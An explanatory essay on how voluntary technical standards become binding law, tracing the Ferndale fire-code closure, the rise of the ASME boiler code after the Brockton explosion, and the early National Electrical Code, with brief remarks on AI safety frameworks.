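# How Voluntary Technical Standards Become Binding, and What That Means for AI Safety

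## What a technical standard is and how it can come to bind

A technical standard is a document that sets out how a product, process or organisation should perform or be built. In the United States, private organisations write most standards through committees of engineers, manufacturers and other interested people. Nobody has to follow a standard until a law, a contract or a court gives it force. Many of today's legal rules on boilers, wiring and buildings began as standards, and legislators, regulators and companies are now taking similar steps with artificial intelligence.

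On 22 October 2026 the city of Ferndale, in Washington State, closed a bar and grill on its main street. According to Whatcom Business Journal's *City issues unsafe to occupy order for Ferndale bar following inspections* (2026), inspectors had found holes in the hood over the cooking equipment, grease on the walls, ductwork and gas lines, and fire-suppression nozzles that looked clogged with grease. They judged the cooking system against the state's 2021 building and fire codes. The International Code Council (ICC), a private non-profit organisation, wrote most of the fire code. The ICC's 2021 edition includes a cleaning rule, which City of Charleston's *Commercial Kitchen Exhaust Inspection Contractors* (2013) reprints for restaurants in South Carolina: "Hoods, grease-removal devices, fans, ducts and other appurtenances shall be cleaned at intervals" set by the code. The newspaper gives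 no section numbers, and Washington amends the ICC's text, so Ferndale's inspectors may have relied on somewhat different wording.

Two short enactments make the ICC's text law in Ferndale. Washington's legislature put the ICC's building and fire codes into effect in every county and city through Revised Code of Washington's *State building code*, which names the codes without printing them. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The city council did the same in Ferndale Municipal Code's *International and Uniform Codes*. Anyone who breaks the adopted code commits a misdemeanour and faces a fine, up to a year in jail, or both, and each day of violation counts as a separate offence. Under Ferndale Municipal Code's *Enforcement*, city officials can also stop work, issue emergency orders and impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000, then up to $1,000 a day if the violation continues.

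The International Code Council (ICC) also provides a draft ordinance, *Sample Legislation for Adoption of the International Fire Code*, with blanks for the name of the jurisdiction and, in the penalty clause, for the offence, the dollar amount and the number of days. The ICC writes the technical rules, but each government sets the penalties for breaking them, and these vary widely between cities. In Marina, California, a violation of the fire code is only an infraction, with a fine of at most $500 (Marina Municipal Code, *Section 112.4*, 2022).

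### The basic terms

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes electrical standards, defines a standard more narrowly. The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, its online dictionary, defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. In *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*, a guide for law teachers, Coglianese stresses that a standard is voluntary because it does not bind by itself and because a nongovernmental organisation produced it.

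Two kinds of document that matter for AI fit these definitions badly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Each leading AI developer writes its own frontier safety framework, without needing an outside committee to agree to it. This document sets out which severe risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Both kinds of document can still acquire legal force, so the broader definition is more useful.

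A code is a set of standards written as rules so that a government can adopt it as law. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), whose electrical code governs much American wiring, calls a standard a code if it covers a broad subject or is "suitable for adoption into law independently of other codes and standards" (quoted in Coglianese). A model code is one that a private body writes for states and cities to adopt, with or without changes. The Revised Code of Washington lists the ICC, the NFPA and a plumbing officials' association as examples of organisations that develop model codes.

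Standards bodies are organisations that draft and publish standards, and most are private. Coglianese counts more than 230 in the United States accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and one of the largest, ASTM International, has over 12,000 standards in print. ANSI accredits a body's drafting process but does not vouch for the engineering in its standards.

The drafting procedure is supposed to end in consensus. Circular A-119, an instruction to federal agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines consensus as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity" (OMB 2020, reposting the 2016 version). To produce a voluntary consensus standard, a body must be open to interested parties and balanced among them, give notice of meetings and time to study drafts, deal fairly with objections, and offer an appeal on procedure. A committee can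 therefore outvote a dissenter, but only after considering the objection.

Conformity assessment is the separate job of checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. OMB's definition includes a manufacturer's own declaration, as well as testing, inspection and certification by others. So even when a standard is strict, the only evidence that a product meets it may be the manufacturer's declaration.

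### Three kinds of requirement

A prescriptive requirement specifies how to comply. In one of Coglianese's examples, the NFPA's fire code bans open-flame devices inside a crop maze. The maze's operator cannot substitute another method, but does not need to work out how fire spreads through dry corn.

A performance requirement specifies a result but not how to achieve it. One example, from a guideline by the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, is "Emergency personnel and equipment must be able to access the building." An architect can meet it with a wide road, a second entrance or something the committee didn't think of. OMB tells federal agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, because they give firms the most freedom in how to reach the result, though it notes that many standards also include requirements that specify the means.

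A process requirement obliges an organisation to have a procedure. Under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization, an organisation must identify its training needs and ensure that staff whose work may significantly affect the environment have had appropriate training. This requirement sets no limit on pollution, so a factory could train all its staff, document the training, and still pollute a river.

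The three kinds of rule differ most in what an inspector has to know. Anyone with a gauge can check that a boiler plate is as thick as the rule requires. To check that the boiler will withstand a given pressure, the inspector needs a test and good reason to think that the result predicts how the boiler will behave in service. A process rule is easy to audit because the auditor looks for records, but passing the audit is evidence of safety only to the extent that following the procedure prevents harm. Drafters can write a process rule before anyone knows the right thickness or the right test, which makes such rules attractive in a young field but also limits what complying with them proves.

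### The routes to binding force

Ferndale's inspectors enforce a standard that a legislature adopted. Legislative adoption is the most direct of six ways a voluntary standard can become binding, and the six differ considerably in who enforces the standard.

| Route | How the standard comes to bind | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in statute or regulation | A legislature or agency makes the text part of the law. | Inspectors, regulators and prosecutors | Closure, fines, in some places jail |
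| Insurance and purchasing conditions | An insurer or buyer makes conformity a term of the policy or contract. | The insurer or the buyer | Dearer or refused cover, a lost sale, damages for breach of contract |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A court uses the standard to judge what a reasonable company would have done. | An injured person who sues | Damages, if the court finds negligence |
| Affirmative defence | A statute lets a defendant defeat a claim by proving that it followed a named standard. | Nobody enforces the standard; the state or a claimant enforces the statute behind it | Loss of the defence, and so exposure to the statute's penalties |
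| Presumption of conformity | EU law presumes that whoever follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements it covers. | Public authorities enforce the law behind the standard | The company must prove compliance another way, or face fines or removal from the market |
| Duty to publish and follow one's own rules | A statute obliges a company to write a safety document, publish it and keep to it. | The state, usually through its attorney general or a regulator | Civil fines for not publishing, or for departing from what the company published |

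The harmonised standards in the European row are those written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The presumption starts once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

When a statute adopts a standard or requires a company to follow its own rules, departing from the text is itself a breach of law. A committee and a legislature choose the text of an adopted standard, but a company chooses its own rules. The company therefore has a reason to promise little, unless the statute also specifies how much those rules must contain.

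With an affirmative defence or a presumption of conformity, the standard stays optional, and a company may satisfy the law by other means. But it then has to persuade a court or an authority that its method was good enough, using its own evidence and at its own expense. Many companies will find it cheaper to follow the standard, which gives the people who drafted it influence over conduct that the law does not require.

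Courts and contracts can make a standard binding without legislation. Penn Program on Regulation's *A Primer on Voluntary Codes and Standards* notes that standards can determine the standard of care in negligence cases (the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable person or company) and that businesses commonly use them in contracts to define performance. A standard is weaker evidence than a statute, and a judge or jury may find that a company was careless even though it met every clause. Purchasing requirements can have a stronger effect when the buyer is large. OMB's instruction to use voluntary consensus standards covers what federal agencies buy as well as what they regulate, so a supplier may have to conform to a standard that no regulation imposes on anyone else.

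A law can mention a standard without making it binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) gives the example of a private electrical code that becomes a legal requirement for building design once a state or city adopts it. Other standards enter the law only as references or guidance and create no formal obligation. The difference depends on the verb in the statute, since a company must follow a document it "shall comply with" but not one it "may consider".

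### Why governments borrow private texts, and the standing objection

Ferndale's council could hardly have written its own fire code, because a small city could not hire the committees of specialists who develop such codes. The chapter that adopts the ICC's fire code also adopts eight other codes by private bodies, on subjects such as plumbing, fuel gas and dangerous buildings, most of them in a sentence or two. OMB makes the same argument for federal agencies, which it says should draw on private expertise and save the cost of developing their own standards.

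The Congressional Research Service points out that standards bodies may fund their drafting by selling copies of the standards, so the builders and electricians who need those copies pay part of the cost.

The other advantage is uniformity. A manufacturer can design one kitchen hood for hundreds of cities if they all adopt the same code, and OMB asks agencies, before choosing a standard, to consider whether other agencies, states and cities already use it. Local amendments reduce this benefit, which is one reason the organizations that write model codes prefer that places adopt them unchanged.

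The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard must report why. According to the Penn Program on Regulation, federal and state agencies have incorporated tens of thousands of provisions from private codes and standards.

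The usual objection is that regulated businesses write their own rules. Coglianese writes that businesses "create and control the decisions of standard-setting organizations", and that this raises the risk of capture, where they take over regulatory power and use it for their own advantage at the public's expense. Industry's presence on a committee is the reason for borrowing the committee's expertise, and it proves capture only if the rules also come out worse for the people they are meant to protect.

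The greasy hood shows how hard it can be to judge whether a standard has been captured. City of Charleston's *Inspection & Cleaning Frequency of Commercial Kitchen Hoods* includes a version of the fire code's hood section. That section requires restaurants that do a lot of charbroiling to have their hoods inspected every three months, and hoods with a build-up of grease to be cleaned according to a second private standard, ANSI/IKECA C10. ANSI's *IKECA* describes IKECA as the trade association of the kitchen exhaust cleaning industry, so the people who clean hoods wrote the rule on how to clean them. They presumably know the most about it, but they also gain if the rule demands more work than safety needs. Restaurant owners, who pay for the cleaning, have the opposite interest, so capture can make a rule too strict as easily as too lax, depending on who writes it.

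OMB calls for balance, with "no single interest dominating the decision-making". It also tells agencies to scrutinise standards that rest on judgement more closely than those that fix units or methods of measurement. Agencies should ask whether membership fees and the way a committee works keep out small firms, public interest groups and the general public.

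## How boiler rules became law

Insurance companies were inspecting American boilers about forty years before any state had a full set of rules for building them. Steam power was spreading quickly and at rising pressures. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that a typical engine ran at 30 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890. By then the country had about 100,000 boilers, and more than 2,000 had exploded in a decade. The deadliest explosion came in April 1865, when three boilers burst on the Mississippi steamship *Sultana* and more than 1,500 people died.

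The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year. The idea came from a discussion club. According to Munich Re, which now owns the company, the club's members reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer and that insurance would give somebody a reason to inspect them properly. They had an English model. Fitch's paper *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, from about 1916, traces this kind of business to an association of Manchester steam users that began inspecting boilers in 1855 but paid nothing when one exploded. Another company added insurance in 1859.

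An early Hartford policy covering a two-boiler plant for $4,000 might cost $40 a year. Fitch estimates that inspections took about half of all premium income, and warns that an insurer who spent less on inspections risked losing far more in claims. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and judged 22,077 of them dangerous. The defects included 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

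Insurers could inspect only the boilers of owners who bought insurance. The American Boiler Manufacturers' Association, founded in 1889, wanted the states to require inspection of every owner's boilers. It campaigned for such laws in 1890, 1891, 1892, 1895 and 1896, and failed each time. Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, explains that legislators feared hardship for the makers and buyers of portable boilers, which drove farm machinery and oil wells. Yet Meier wrote that those "needing the inspection most opposed it most violently," and counted 1,985 explosions in country districts between 1886 and 1896, against 157 in cities and towns, where most of the steam power was.

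### Brockton and the Massachusetts rules

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It brought down a wing of the building with about 200 people inside, and fire spread through the wreckage within minutes. Fifty-eight people died and 117 others were injured, according to *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an account in the Hartford company's magazine, The Locomotive. Several of ASME's histories, including *145 Years and Counting*, mistakenly date the explosion to 10 March. The Locomotive's account, written the following month, reports that workers fired up the boiler on Sunday 19 March and that it exploded on the Monday. City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) also gives the 20th.

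Hartford had insured and inspected the boiler since 1891, when it was built. An inspector had examined its interior on 28 December 1904 and pronounced it perfectly safe. The weakness was in the long seam of the shell, a lap seam, in which the edges of the rolled plate overlap and rivets pass through both layers. A crack can start on the hidden face between the layers and grow through most of the metal before the boiler leaks or the crack becomes visible. In a butt joint, the alternative, the edges meet and riveted straps cover the join.

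Hartford had an interest in calling the crack undetectable because its own inspector had passed the boiler, but two state inspectors were among the five experts who told the inquest that no known test could find such cracks. A safety plug designed to melt when the water ran low had also survived intact, which counts against the usual explanation that the engineer was careless. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors nevertheless wrote in a centenary article that the boiler overheated and that the chief engineer had never trusted it. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and blamed "a danger in the structural form of the boiler, almost impossible of detection".

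More inspection could not fix this problem, because a competent inspector with every reason to look hard could not see the crack. The remaining options were to change how people built boilers or to run the existing ones at lower pressure, and either would need a rule.

A second shoe factory explosion followed at Lynn in 1906, and according to ASME, the governor then used an inaugural address to demand action. Massachusetts created a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. The Massachusetts General Court passed *An Act Relative to the Operation and Inspection of Steam Boilers* (1908) the same year. The rules limited pressures, capping cast-iron boilers at 25 psi, and covered details such as plugs and rivets. *The True Harnessing of Steam* credits ASME with assembling the board, but the society's other histories and the National Board's credit the state. A government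 wrote these binding boiler rules before the private code existed.

### Twenty-two stamps

Ohio passed its own boiler law in 1911, and other states followed. Nobody could use a boiler in a state unless it met that state's requirements, which made compliance difficult and expensive for manufacturers, according to *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, the principal safety engineer of California's pressure vessel unit. Each state with a law might also require its own stamp on the metal. In *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Brennan quotes C. E. Gorton, chairman of the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, as saying he had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps.

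Manufacturers backed Gorton's society, which lobbied states to adopt the same code. They wanted to sell one design in every state, and careful ones also gained if the law forced cheaper competitors to buy better steel.

Edward D. Meier had both an engineer's and a manufacturer's interest in boiler rules. He was president of ASME in 1911, when the society agreed to write a code. According to ASME, he was also president of the Heine Boiler Company and active in the manufacturers' association. Meier's 1903 article shows what that association wanted from government. Its members had helped to defeat a Senate bill on steamboat boilers in the 1890s, partly because the bill's drafters had written the technical rules in private without consulting plate makers, boiler builders or shipowners. Meier complained that some of the rules would have tied up much of the country's shipping, but also that the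 bill's tests for steel were looser than the association's own. By 1903 the manufacturers were willing to be regulated if they had a hand in the rules, and their association was asking Congress for an expert commission with every interest represented.

ASME appointed its committee on 15 September 1911. John A. Stevens, a consulting engineer who had sat on the Massachusetts board, chaired it and brought the state's experience directly into the private code. The other members were three boiler manufacturers, including Meier, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors. Half of the eight members therefore made boilers or boiler plate. A separate advisory committee of 17 included two representatives of boiler users and one of boiler insurers. Neither committee had a member representing the people who worked around boilers.

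The committee delivered its rules in February 1915, though the code is dated 1914. In its covering letter, reprinted in the California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), the committee wrote that its main object was safe boilers, but that it had also tried to avoid "undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice". This limited how much the code could change. Manufacturers already knew how to build most of what it required, and its purpose was to stop others from building worse boilers.

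Some manufacturers still objected. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to ASME in 1914 protesting "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. Other makers disliked limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted separate inspection rules. A company whose designs were already close to what the committee considered good practice had much less to fear than one with an unusual design.

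### How the code spread

ASME notes that its first boiler code was a single book of 114 small pages. A state could adopt it without hiring anyone to write separate rules. The Wisconsin Industrial Commission had put its own boiler rules into effect on 18 January 1915, less than a month before ASME's committee reported. By the end of November it had amended them substantially to bring them closer to ASME's. Governments gained another reason to adopt the code in October 1916, when, according to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*, ASME set up a conference committee open only to representatives of states and cities that had adopted it or were about to.

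When California adopted its boiler rules, it brought in people whom the private committee had left out. The legislature had given the Industrial Accident Commission power to issue safety orders, and the commission asked two unpaid committees, in San Francisco and Los Angeles, to draft the orders for boilers. A boiler maker chaired the San Francisco committee, whose members included Standard Oil (as a user), the Hartford company, the city's public works board, a metal trades association, the boilermakers' union and two locals of the steam engineers' union. The Los Angeles committee had a similar mixture, with a firemen's local and a second insurer. The commission held public hearings in the autumn of 1916, which led to few changes, and the orders took effect on 1 January 1917.

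The orders made the whole ASME code part of California law. They printed the code in full until 1925, when the state began citing it instead. California amended several paragraphs, but all the changes concerned boilers already in place. The unions and other local members thus had a say in how the state treated old boilers, inspection and certificates, while the rules for building new boilers came unchanged from ASME's committee. This kept the design rules uniform. If each state's committee had rewritten them to suit its members, manufacturers would again have needed twenty-two stamps.

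Western boiler makers worried that a national code would let eastern firms dominate their market. Cook reports instead that California's leading manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and built them 30 per cent more cheaply. The evidence is thin because it concerns one unnamed firm, includes no production figures, and seems to come from the commission's own safety bulletins. The three years also included the American part of the First World War, when factories presumably wanted more boilers anyway. Still, the evidence suggests that the code did not ruin western makers, or at least not the largest of them.

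South Carolina became the last state to pass a boiler law in 2005, after thirty years and twenty bills. The National Board, which supported the law, attributes the delay to opposition from companies that used pressure equipment, and to supporters' failure to talk to those companies or work closely enough with legislators. The successful bill left out pressure vessels other than boilers, which removed the main objection. It was already moving through the legislature when a boiler explosion killed an operator, Tommy Jarvis, whose family then lobbied for it.

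### The pressure formula

The heart of the ASME code was a way to calculate how much pressure a boiler could safely carry. Steam inside a cylinder pushes outwards and tries to split it lengthwise. For each inch of length, the force pulling the two halves apart is the pressure times the inside diameter, and two thicknesses of plate resist it, one on each side. The stress in the plate is therefore the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. Setting that stress equal to the strength of the steel gives the bursting pressure. The code then allows for the weakness of the riveted seam and divides by a margin:

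P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

P is the maximum allowable working pressure in psi. TS is the tensile strength of the plate, meaning the stress at which it breaks, and t is its minimum thickness in inches. E is the efficiency of the joint, meaning its strength as a fraction of the solid plate's strength, and R is the inside radius in inches. FS is the factor of safety, which the 1914 code set at 5 for new boilers.

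Suppose a boiler has a radius of 30 inches, half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 psi, and a joint 85 per cent as strong as the plate. Multiplying the plate's thickness by its strength and by 0.85 gives 23,375, and dividing by the radius gives a calculated bursting pressure of about 779 psi. A safety factor of 5 limits the boiler to about 156 psi, while a factor of 4 allows about 195 psi, a quarter more.

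An inspector can measure or look up each input to the formula. The plate maker stamped the tensile strength on the plate, and for old steel of unknown strength the code required inspectors to assume 55,000 psi. Rules published by the Iowa Legislature (2025) still contain the same formula and assumption. The maker also had to test each finished power boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, or about 234 psi in the example.

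None of this would reveal a crack like the one at Brockton, because the inspector enters the plate's full thickness even though the crack has thinned it at one point. The factor of safety is partly an allowance for such faults. The code also restricted lengthwise lap seams. Even on steam-heating boilers, it allowed them only up to 15 psi and a diameter of 60 inches. The Grover boiler was 72 inches across and powered a factory.

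### What happened to old boilers

A rule covering only new boilers would not have affected the thousands of lap-seam boilers already in use. California let owners keep using them if an inspector found them safe, with a water-pressure test where necessary, and lowered the permitted pressure as the boilers aged. It also capped their pressure at 165 psi and, like ASME's original text, allowed no pressure on a boiler with a crack along its lengthwise seam.

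Cook reproduces a table from 1921 comparing the factors of safety that different governments required. A higher factor means a lower pressure.

| Rules | Lap seam, up to 5 years old | Lap seam, over 10 years | Lap seam, over 20 years | Second-hand lap seam | New boiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1917 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| New York, 1920 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Wisconsin, 1920 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
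| Massachusetts, 1919 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

In three of these four states, owners could run a fairly young lap-seam boiler closer to its calculated breaking point than a brand-new boiler built to the code. This is hard to justify on engineering grounds, since the old design was more dangerous, and makes more sense as a concession to people who had bought their boilers before the rules existed. California then withdrew the concession gradually. Raising the safety factor from 4.5 to 5.5 cuts the allowed pressure by 18 per cent, so owners who needed full pressure would eventually have to buy a new boiler but could choose when to do so.

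Massachusetts, where the Grover factory had stood, was stricter at every age. Its factor of 8 for second-hand boilers cut their permitted pressure by more than a third compared with new ones, which must have made them hard to sell. Every state in the table used a factor of 5 for new boilers, but Massachusetts still applied its own rules to them instead of ASME's. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules*, the state's board must now either write rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization".

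California also made concessions. Its 1917 orders exempted boilers on farms, on railways and in cars, although farm boilers had perhaps the worst record in Meier's figures. By 1925 the commission had dropped the exemptions for farms and railways. The revised orders also counted a boiler's age by its time under steam rather than from its date of construction, which favoured owners of reserve boilers like the one at Brockton.

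### Inspectors and the stamp

Even with identical rules, manufacturers would not have had a national market if each state had insisted on sending its own inspector. Carl O. Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, set out to solve this in 1919, and that December he and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board. Myers said in 1921 that its aims were "one code, one inspector, and one stamp", and he called it "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee". According to the National Board's own history, ASME gave it a seat on that committee before the Board held its first general meeting in 1921. Inspectors could then report faults in the code directly to the people who wrote it.

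A manufacturer built the boiler to the ASME code, a qualified inspector examined it in the shop, and the manufacturer stamped it and filed a report of its details with the National Board. Inspectors in other member states could then rely on the stamp and the report. Inspectors qualified through a common examination, and California's 1925 orders required a score of 75 per cent on it. By 1924, Brennan reports, 75 manufacturers had authority to register boilers, 338 inspectors held National Board commissions and some 20,000 boilers carried its stamp. Because a stamp gave access to so many markets, it also gave its owners power over competitors. ASME faced a federal antitrust suit in 1970 and later lost the Hydrolevel case in the Supreme Court.

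Most states did not need to hire many inspectors because insurers already employed them. California excused an insured boiler from the state's annual inspection if the insurer's rules matched the state's orders and its inspector had passed the state's examination. The insurer had to report each inspection within 21 days. Before 1917, an owner who lost coverage could keep running the boiler uninsured, but now the insurer had to tell the commission at once whenever it refused or cancelled a policy, and why.

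The arrangement suited the state because an insurer who passed a bad boiler could expect to pay for the damage. California also accepted inspectors employed by the company that owned the boiler, though that incentive was weaker for them. They too needed a state certificate and had to file reports, but their employer bore the cost of any shutdown they ordered. In 1920, according to figures that Cook takes from The Locomotive, insurers' inspectors made 393,900 internal inspections, found 23,063 dangerous defects and declared 1,139 boilers uninsurable.

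### Why the safety factor came down

The committee of 1911 had asked ASME for a permanent successor to revise the rules "as the state of the art advances". The most important revisions lowered the factor of safety. The factor on tensile strength was 5 until the Second World War, when the committees cut it to 4 to save steel, according to a history by Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder reprinted in Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2017).

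The cut may have been reversed for a time. The opening post of *1949 Code Allowables* (jharris3), a thread on an engineers' forum, lists the stress that the code allowed for one common steel as 13,750 psi in 1943, 11,000 in 1949 and 13,750 again in 1952. If the steel's strength was 55,000 psi, those figures correspond to safety factors of 4, 5 and 4. The committee seems to have withdrawn the wartime factor once steel was plentiful, then restored it after deciding that it had been safe enough.

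By the 1990s most other countries set allowable stresses without such a factor on tensile strength, and users of the ASME code were at a disadvantage abroad because their designs needed more metal. In 1996 the code committees asked an affiliated research council whether a lower factor would be safe. The council reviewed half a century of improvements in design, analysis and testing and reported that a lower factor would be safe. The committees began lowering the factor to about 3.5 in 1998. That would raise the calculated limit for the boiler in the example to about 223 psi. For many materials, though, a separate limit based on the stress at which steel starts to deform permanently would keep the pressure lower.

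Commercial pressure prompted the question, but the committees had good evidence for their answer in decades of service records from vessels built to the code. They also had better ways of finding hidden flaws than the inspectors at Brockton had. Some states were still wary. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board reaffirmed in 2007 that owners of existing vessels could not use the new, higher stresses in their calculations and had to stay within the limits that applied when the vessel was built.

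## How electrical wiring rules became law

Fire insurers wrote many of the first American rules for electrical wiring, because they paid for the fires that bad wiring caused. Thomas Edison made a practical light bulb in 1879, and his generating station in Lower Manhattan began supplying power in 1882. Mill owners soon wired buildings that they had lit with lanterns. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) reports that one group of insurers, the Associated Factory Mutual companies, found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it insured.

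An insurer with losses like these can act without legislation by refusing to cover a building, or charging more, until the owner fixes the wiring. To do this consistently, it needs written rules and people to check that buildings follow them. Earley notes that most electrical inspectors of the time came from the insurance industry.

### Five sets of rules

The power companies tried early on to help write the rules. In August 1890 their trade association, the National Electric Light Association, met representatives of fourteen insurance organisations at Cape May, and they set up a joint bureau to write one code. According to the minutes of the 1896 National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, the bureau's subcommittee completed the code and insurers' associations around the country adopted it. But the bureau's president never reconvened it, and the insurers revised the rules without the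 power companies. In March 1893 an insurers' body, the Underwriters' National Electric Association, published its own national code, according to Mike Holt Enterprises, a publisher of electrical training material. By the end of 1895 the country had five recognised standards, according to the NFPA in *Growth, challenges, and milestones*, an article in Fire & Safety Journal Americas.

Wiring rules differed and kept changing, which was expensive. The president of the light association told the 1896 conference that power companies often had to throw out large stocks of material that no longer met the rules.

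The conference met at ASME's headquarters in New York on 18 and 19 March 1896, and one of its first arguments was over how much current a copper wire could safely carry. For thick size 0000 wire, the light association and the Factory Mutual insurers allowed 175 amperes, while the National Board of Fire Underwriters, another insurers' body, allowed 218. Arthur Kennelly, a consulting engineer whose measurements were the basis for the lower figure, explained that the limits depended on how hot the wire was allowed to get. The stricter rule allowed it to run 18°F above the surrounding air, the looser one about 25°F, and new British rules 30°F. Kennelly considered a wire safe from fire if a person could keep a bare hand closed around it, which was possible up to about 122°F. On an 86°F summer day, that allowed a rise of 36°F.

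Alfred Stone, an architect, asked whether milder heat might still damage the insulation. Kennelly knew of no such danger. The committee that wrote the final code evidently took the question more seriously. The 1897 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* allowed a 0000 wire to carry 312 amperes with weatherproof covering but only 210 with rubber. A note explained that the lower limit was meant to stop heat from slowly ruining the rubber, not to keep it from catching fire.

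Insurers sometimes preferred a less cautious rule, because they needed people to keep building things to insure. The National Board had already raised its limits by about a quarter after installers complained about the cost of copper. Earley quotes a speaker at the conference who warned that very high standards would "stagnate the whole business" and leave no money for premiums.

The conference accepted a recommendation to let makers of electrical equipment attend and speak but not vote on rules. S. Dana Greene, a General Electric delegate, sat on the committee that made the recommendation and agreed to it. He then suggested a drafting committee without any manufacturers, which had seven members after some additions. Three represented insurers, and the others represented electrical engineers, street railways, power companies and architects. Fifteen years later, half the members of ASME's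 boiler committee came from firms that made boilers or boiler plate.

The committee sent its draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe. Delegates from nine national associations then voted unanimously to recommend the result, which became the first National Electrical Code in 1897. Although it was a joint work, it was published as the "Rules and Requirements" of the National Board of Fire Underwriters.

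### From insurers to city inspectors

Insurers could enforce the code only on work they knew about. William Brophy told the conference that established contractors in Boston were ready to follow the rules. Others underbid them, did the work badly and told neither the insurance board nor the city's wire inspector. Raising premiums would not stop these contractors, who would have moved on to the next job before anyone found the faulty wiring.

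Some governments had already set up wiring inspection. Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. Pittsburgh's ordinances had created an inspection bureau, which handed out a manual combining the ordinances with the insurers' rules. Morris Mead, who ran the city's Bureau of Electricity, told the conference that its rules "should not be set up as a picture to be looked at" and offered to give them the force of local law. He planned to put whatever the conference adopted into Pittsburgh's next manual.

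A city could take over enforcement of the 1897 code without rewriting it, because the code left many decisions to "the Inspection Department having jurisdiction," which could be an insurer's or a city's. The department also had discretion in applying the rules. For example, the code required owners to insulate a generator's frame from the floor, but where this was impracticable, the department could waive the requirement in writing if the owner grounded the frame. Today's codes call this office the "authority having jurisdiction," and a city or state inspector usually approves the installation.

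The Underwriters' National Electric Association sponsored the code until 1911, when it dissolved and the NFPA took over. Insurers remained influential. William Henry Merrill, who had represented the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1896, became president of the NFPA in 1911, and he also ran the laboratory that tested electrical products.

### A private test and a label

Merrill was an electrical inspector from Boston who went to Chicago to deal with fires at the 1893 World's Fair, where the jute front of an electrical exhibit kept catching fire. With insurers' backing, he soon founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical equipment and write standards for it. Four of UL's presidents have chaired the committee that writes the electrical code, according to Earley.

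A wiring code can specify where a circuit breaker goes, but an inspector cannot test on site whether the breaker works. A laboratory does that separately, by testing samples from the manufacturer against a product standard. If the samples pass, the laboratory adds the product to its published list and lets the manufacturer put the laboratory's label on it. The wiring code requires listed products in many places, and the inspector looks for the label.

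Within two years of the first code, insurers were telling electricians in advance which fittings they would accept. The 1899 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* listed approved fittings in a supplement and advised against using any others.

An electrician who installs an unlisted breaker where the code calls for a listed one can fail the inspection and have to replace it, so hardly anyone in the trade will buy unlisted breakers. This makes the private test a condition of sale in practice, even where shops may legally sell breakers without it. Electricians also have to follow the manufacturer's instructions when they install listed equipment. According to EC&M's *Top 25 Changes to the 2026 National Electrical Code*, these instructions may now be stricter than the code but may not relax it.

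Since manufacturers pay for the tests, somebody needs to check the laboratories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency, decides which private laboratories it will recognise for testing workplace equipment. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Recognizes Norway Site for Product Safety Testing and Certification* (2026) describes one such decision. OSHA staff visited the site in 2025 and found that it did not meet some of the requirements, and the company then corrected the problems. OSHA received no comments from the public.

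### Which edition is law where

Cities still adopt the code by ordinance, but most states now adopt it statewide. OSHA can also cite it against employers, as EC&M's *Codes vs. Standards* (2019) notes. On 1 October 2025, 20 states used the 2023 edition, 19 the 2020 edition, five the 2017 edition and two still the 2008 edition, according to a breakdown published by the equipment maker Eaton with a map from the NFPA. The remaining four are presumably Arizona, Illinois, Mississippi and Missouri, which BHS, another supplier, lists as having no statewide electrical code. Cities and counties there can adopt their own.

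*Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code* (Morris, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 19 states had adopted the 2023 edition in some form and six had moved to the 2026 edition. That left about half the states with an older edition or no statewide code. Wisconsin had only just moved from the 2017 edition to the 2023 edition. Massachusetts was among the quicker states, and its amended 2026 edition took effect on 24 April (ICC NTA, *New Massachusetts Electrical Code in Effect*, 2026). Washington State adopted the 2026 edition in the autumn (Occupational Health & Safety, *Washington Updates Electrical Safety Code and Workplace Accommodation Rules*, 2026).

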